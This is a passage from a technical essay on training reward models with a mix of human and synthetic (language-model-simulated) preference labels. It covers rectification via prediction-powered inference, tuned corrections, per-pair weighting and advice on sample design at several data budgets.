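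The same regression would work on preference pairs if the developer knew what share of people prefers each response. Estimating that share requires several judges per prompt, as in Community Alignment. The weights may not carry over to new subjects. Wang, Khoo and Wang claim only that the weights work for new questions in the same survey.

### Correcting labels by their average error

If people and synthetic users label some of the same pairs, the developer can measure the average error in the synthetic labels and subtract it. This is rectification, which statisticians know as prediction-powered inference.

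Suppose synthetic users pick the longer response on 70% of 10,000 pairs. Real people label a random 200 of these pairs and pick the longer response on 55%, while the synthetic users pick it on 68% of the same 200. The synthetic users overstate the preference for length by 13 points, so the corrected figure is 70 − 13 = 57%.

This is close to the 55% from the human labels alone. The only information the 10,000 synthetic labels add is that the 200 sampled pairs were slightly less favourable to long responses than the full set. Synthetic labels can either reduce or increase the noise in the estimate.

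To see when, let $d$ be the share of pairs on which the human and the synthetic user disagree. On each pair, the human label minus the synthetic one is 0 if they agree and +1 or −1 if they don't. The average difference is −0.13, so its variance is $d - 0.13^2$. The correction beats the human labels alone if

$$\frac{d - 0.13^2}{200} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{10{,}000} < \frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{200}$$

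which gives $d < 0.26$. When people and synthetic users disagree on more than about 26% of pairs, the correction is noisier than ignoring the synthetic users.

That is a demanding standard. On difficult PRISM pairs, the Llama models that Ryan and colleagues tested disagreed with the real person about 45% of the time. Even people may not agree with each other often enough to meet it. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers judged the same 50 comparisons for each of two tasks. They disagreed on 20% of the helpfulness comparisons and 40% of the summary comparisons.

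The solution is to apply only part of the correction. *PPI++* (2023) multiplies the synthetic part by a number $\lambda$:

$$\hat p = \bar y_{200} + \lambda\left(\bar f_{10{,}000} - \bar f_{200}\right)$$

Here $\bar y$ is the average of the human labels and $\bar f$ the average of the synthetic ones. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the plain correction, and $\lambda = 0$ uses only the human labels. With $n$ human and $N$ synthetic labels, the least noisy choice is

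$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(y, f)}{(1 + n/N)\,\text{Var}(f)}$$

so the better the synthetic labels track the human ones, the more they count. With enough data, the tuned estimate is never noisier than the human labels alone. The table applies both versions to the example at different levels of disagreement. The human labels alone have a typical error of 3.5 points.

| Disagreement | Error, plain correction | Best $\lambda$ | Error, tuned correction | Human labels the tuned estimate is worth |
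|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | ±3.1 | 0.64 | ±2.8 | 313 |
| 26% | ±3.5 | 0.50 | ±3.1 | 258 |
| 32% | ±3.9 | 0.36 | ±3.3 | 227 |
| 45% | ±4.7 | 0.07 | ±3.5 | 201 |

With 200 human labels, adding 10,000 synthetic labels helps as much as adding 27 human labels at 32% disagreement, but only as much as adding one at 45%. More synthetic labels wouldn't help, because almost all of the remaining noise comes from the 200 human labels.

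### Rectification inside training

A reward model needs corrected training as well as corrected averages. The same formula works with the training penalty $L$ in place of the share:

$$L(\theta) = L_n^{\text{human}}(\theta) + \lambda\left(L_N^{\text{synthetic}}(\theta) - L_n^{\text{synthetic}}(\theta)\right)$$

*DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a close relative of this method with DPO to train image generators. When the human and synthetic labels for a pair agree, the pair counts like any other. When they disagree, the method adds the penalty for the human label many times over and subtracts the penalty for the synthetic label almost as many times. With 200 human-labelled pairs and 10,000 others, the multiples are 51 and 50. These large multiples are the source of the noise, since one careless human label has the weight of 51 ordinary labels.

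The experiment started with 5,000 human-labelled image pairs, kept the human labels on 1,250, and used a vision-language model to relabel the rest. The model's labels agreed with people's about 80% of the time, which is good enough for the plain correction. An automatic preference model then scored the pictures from the larger of two image generators.

| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| 1,250 human pairs | 22.57 |
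| 1,250 human and 3,750 synthetic pairs, simply mixed | 22.61 |
| The same mixture, with correction | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human pairs | 22.84 |

The correction recovered nearly all the improvement that the extra human labels would have added. In another test, with the smaller generator, Pham and colleagues held the human pairs at about 1,200 and increased the synthetic pairs from 3,000 to 98,000. Simple mixing performed best at 8,000 synthetic pairs and then got worse, while the corrected version stayed roughly level.

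One result casts doubt on the size of the benefit. When the labels came from CLIP, an older model that agreed with people only about half the time, the corrected version of the smaller generator still scored 21.90, compared with 21.76 for the human pairs alone. Chance-level labels carry no information about taste, so some of the gain probably comes from a side effect of the training method or from noise in the scores.

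Rectification also assumes that the human-labelled pairs resemble the synthetic ones. A developer who borrows human labels from PRISM, which has short answers from older models, would measure the synthetic labels' error on those answers rather than on a current assistant's. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by weighting each human-labelled pair by how much more likely the current model is to write those two responses than the model that wrote them. For long responses these weights can be very large, so a handful of pairs could dominate the correction.

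Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, question whether developers should remove all of the bias. They show that any fully unbiased correction has a noise floor set by the number of human labels, however many synthetic labels the developer adds, except when the two kinds of label are perfectly correlated. They therefore allow some bias in exchange for less noise. If $B$ is the bias of the synthetic labels and $S/n$ is the noise that remains after the best unbiased correction, the ideal share of the bias to remove is

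$$a^* = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

In the example with 32% disagreement, the ideal correction removes 94% of a 13-point bias. If the bias were only 3 points, the ideal would be about 45%, and the typical error would fall from 3.3 points to 2.2. But with 200 pairs, the developer can measure the bias only to within about four points, so they can't tell a 3-point bias from none. Frankel and colleagues estimate these quantities continuously during training. On models of up to 3 billion parameters, they report better results than earlier corrections when human feedback is scarce.

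### Showing the synthetic user a few real choices

Rectification measures errors across a whole population, so it provides little information about the particular person a synthetic user represents. Showing the language model some of that person's past choices might provide more. FSPO also used its participants' own choices, but to tailor the assistant's answers. Here the choices inform the model that labels the data, and a synthetic user based on a real person can then label thousands of pairs.

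He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PERSONAJUDGE* with 32 trained annotators. Each annotator judged 100 pairs of responses for helpfulness, harmlessness or, in ten cases, both, choosing A, B or neutral. The annotators then explained their reasoning aloud while watching replays of their sessions. The researchers set aside 60 of each person's judgments for testing and drew examples from the other 40. They gave four language models one, two, four or eight examples, with or without the person's spoken reasons and a log of clicks and reading times.

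| What the model saw | Accuracy, harmlessness | Accuracy, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Examples, average of all 64 set-ups | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Past choices only | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past choices with spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, eight choices with reasons | 58.1% | 55.8% |

Random guessing among three options would get 33%. Examples containing only choices, as in an ordinary preference dataset, raised accuracy by 3.7 points on one task and 0.5 on the other. The best set-up gained 9.9 and 5.8 points over the same model without examples, but it may do less well on new people because the researchers picked it from 64. Adding the log of clicks usually made the labels worse. Accuracy rose with up to four examples and then levelled off.

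In a control, the model saw another person's examples. For harmlessness, accuracy was 45.0% with another person's examples and 47.7% with the user's own. For helpfulness, it was 47.1% and 51.5%, respectively. Another person's examples gave no higher accuracy than no examples, so the gain came from information about the individual.

That information was modest. Always guessing each person's most common answer did about as well as the average set-up. On the roughly one-fifth of pairs where a person disagreed with the majority, the simulated judgment was right 36–37% of the time. He et al. point out that always guessing the majority answer would get all of these pairs wrong, while guessing at random would get a third right. The annotators who often disagreed with the majority were the hardest to simulate, and they are the people a developer most needs to represent.

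The language models are also old, and newer ones may make better use of the examples. A developer with more data could fine-tune the simulator on real behaviour, as Suh and colleagues did.

Conditioning synthetic users on real people's choices corrects the labels only slightly, but it does correct the mix of personas if those people are typical of the assistant's users. This is because each synthetic user then represents a real person.

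### Training on real and synthetic pairs together

The simplest approach is to train on both synthetic and real data, either by mixing them or by pretraining on synthetic pairs and then fine-tuning on real ones. Lambert notes that academic studies find synthetic preference data about as good as human data, yet leading AI companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

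Banerjee and colleagues studied what a fixed budget buys when human preference pairs are priced at $1.30 each and synthetic ones at one or two cents. For the synthetic pairs, a language model wrote opening messages using random personas from PersonaHub, and a judge model voted 32 times on each pair of responses. The personas varied the questions but not the labels. They tuned three small open-weight models with DPO at each budget, and another language model compared their outputs with reference answers.

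For helpfulness, most of the gain from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars' worth, or roughly 20,000–40,000 pairs, and then levelled off. The same money bought 150–300 human pairs, which barely changed the models. Human data matched synthetic data on helpfulness at $13,000, or 10,000 pairs, for only two of the three models, and it never did so on summaries.

Training on small human datasets sometimes reduced performance. A Qwen model's summaries won 41% of comparisons before training but only 20% after training on 230 human pairs, and the model needed about 6,000 pairs to recover its original win rate. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a little fine-tuning damaged a skill the model already had.

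They then mixed the two sources within a $13,000 budget, spending 95–99% of it on human data, but synthetic pairs still outnumbered human ones in most of the helpfulness mixtures because they cost much less. Almost none of the mixtures beat the better of the two sources alone. On summaries, a Llama model won 52–56% of comparisons after training on the mixtures, compared with 59% after training on human data alone and 72% after training on the best-performing amount of synthetic data.

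These results probably make synthetic data look better than it is, because a language model both labelled that data and graded the tuned models. The tuned models are also assistants rather than reward models, so the study doesn't show how well either source of data predicts real people's choices.

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, trained reward models and tested them on trusted preference pairs. They used 45,000 human choices from Arena, the site behind Chatbot Arena, and 110,000 pairs labelled by Gemini 3 Flash without personas. Synthetic data alone did badly, and the plain mixture did no better than the human data alone. The mixture became the best of all once the researchers learned a weight for each pair, as follows:

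1. Train the reward model with every pair at a weight of 1.
2. Measure its penalty on a small target set of trusted pairs.
3. Calculate how that penalty would have changed if each training pair had counted slightly more.
4. Raise the weights of the pairs that would have lowered the penalty, lower the others, and repeat.

This applies persona weighting to individual labels, so it can reduce the influence of wrong labels as well as correct the mix. A related test used 155,577 Arena choices for training and maths, science and coding preferences as the target. Learned weights reduced the loss on new pairs from 0.663 without weights to 0.557. Always predicting 50% would give a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned very little that applied to the target.

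Driss and colleagues also split the trusted pairs between training and weighting. They had between about 1,700 and 6,800 such pairs to add to 33,000 Arena choices. For each number of pairs they tested, the best result came from using 250 to set the weights and training directly on the rest.

They also give a theoretical reason to doubt that fine-tuning alone can repair a model pretrained on synthetic labels. In a simplified linear model with fewer real examples than features, even slightly wrong synthetic labels teach the model to rely on an irrelevant feature. Fine-tuning on the real examples can't fully undo this, no matter how much synthetic data the model was pretrained on. Using the real examples to choose which synthetic ones to train on removes the error if enough of the synthetic labels are correct. A large language model isn't a linear regression, so this result is a reason to compare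 the two methods but doesn't prove that fine-tuning fails.

Another option is to keep the human labels and use synthetic users only to estimate how contested each one is. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) had a Llama model vote ten times on each human-labelled pair. The reward model then had to score the human's choice above the other response, by a margin that grew from zero as the vote became more lopsided. To test this, three annotators estimated how many people in ten would prefer each response in new pairs. On 25 pairs from PRISM, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.47 to 0.66. With so few pairs, the true value behind the 0.47 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7, and across 100 pairs from the datasets used in training, the correlation rose only from 0.73 to 0.75. The method suits personas well,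 because disagreement among them would affect the size of a preference but could not reverse it.

### How a small real sample can mislead

All of these methods treat the real sample as the truth. If ten people each label 20 pairs, and labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the 200 labels carry as much information as about 69 independent ones. Treating them all as independent makes the corrected figure look more certain than it is. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) addresses this by calculating $\lambda$ and the error from whole groups of labels, such as all of one person's.

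Splitting the sample by persona makes each correction noisier. A developer might want separate corrections for ten kinds of persona, because synthetic users may overstate one group's taste for long answers and understate another's. With 20 pairs per group and 32% disagreement, each correction would be off by about 12 points.

Collecting more labels doesn't fix a skewed sample. Rectification, for example, is unbiased only with respect to the people who did the labelling. Suppose the product's users prefer concise answers 60 to 40, but the crowd workers who supply the labels prefer detailed ones 55 to 45. Reweighting and rectification would both move the synthetic users towards the crowd workers' preferences and wrongly favour detailed answers.

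Human datasets also differ in quality. Banerjee and colleagues found that one widely used source of human preferences did much worse than another, even after they removed duplicates and restricted it to relevant subjects. Correcting synthetic users against a poor human source may make them worse.

### What to do with 200, 2,000 or 20,000 real pairs

However much real data the developer collects, it should consist of a few choices from each of many people who resemble the product's users, on prompts drawn at random from those the assistant receives. Synthetic users should label the same pairs, which costs almost nothing and shows how often they disagree with the real people. The developer should reserve some people's data for testing and not use it for training or correction.

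With 200 pairs, say four from each of 50 people, the developer should use the data to check the synthetic users rather than to train the reward model. That is enough data to detect whether the synthetic users strongly overrate length or formatting, and to fit either a tuned correction to a few such averages or weights on two or three broad types of persona. If the synthetic and human labels disagree on well over 25% of pairs, the synthetic labels add little to the human ones, and changing the labelling model will probably help more than any correction. Since these uses leave no pairs for testing, the developer can compare reward models on Community Alignment or PRISM, though their participants may differ from the product's users.

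With 2,000 real preference pairs, the best plan depends on whether the reward model is pooled or user-conditioned. For a pooled model, the developer could collect four choices from each of 500 people and keep the choices of 200 of them for testing. Of the remaining 1,200 pairs, the developer can use about 250 to set the weights on the synthetic pairs and the rest for training. The 800 test pairs measure accuracy to within about two points, so they will confirm only fairly large improvements. For a user-conditioned model, it makes more sense to collect ten choices from each of 200 people, show the labelling model four of each person's choices, and check its labels against the other six. Repeating the check with four choices from a different person shows whether the synthetic users have learned anything about individuals.

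With 20,000 pairs, the developer should first train a reward model on the human data alone. Banerjee and colleagues found human data competitive at about 10,000 pairs on one of their two tasks, so this baseline may be hard to beat. The developer can then add synthetic pairs with learned weights, mainly for prompts and groups of users with little real data. The developer should leave the synthetic pairs out if they don't improve predictions for the held-out people.
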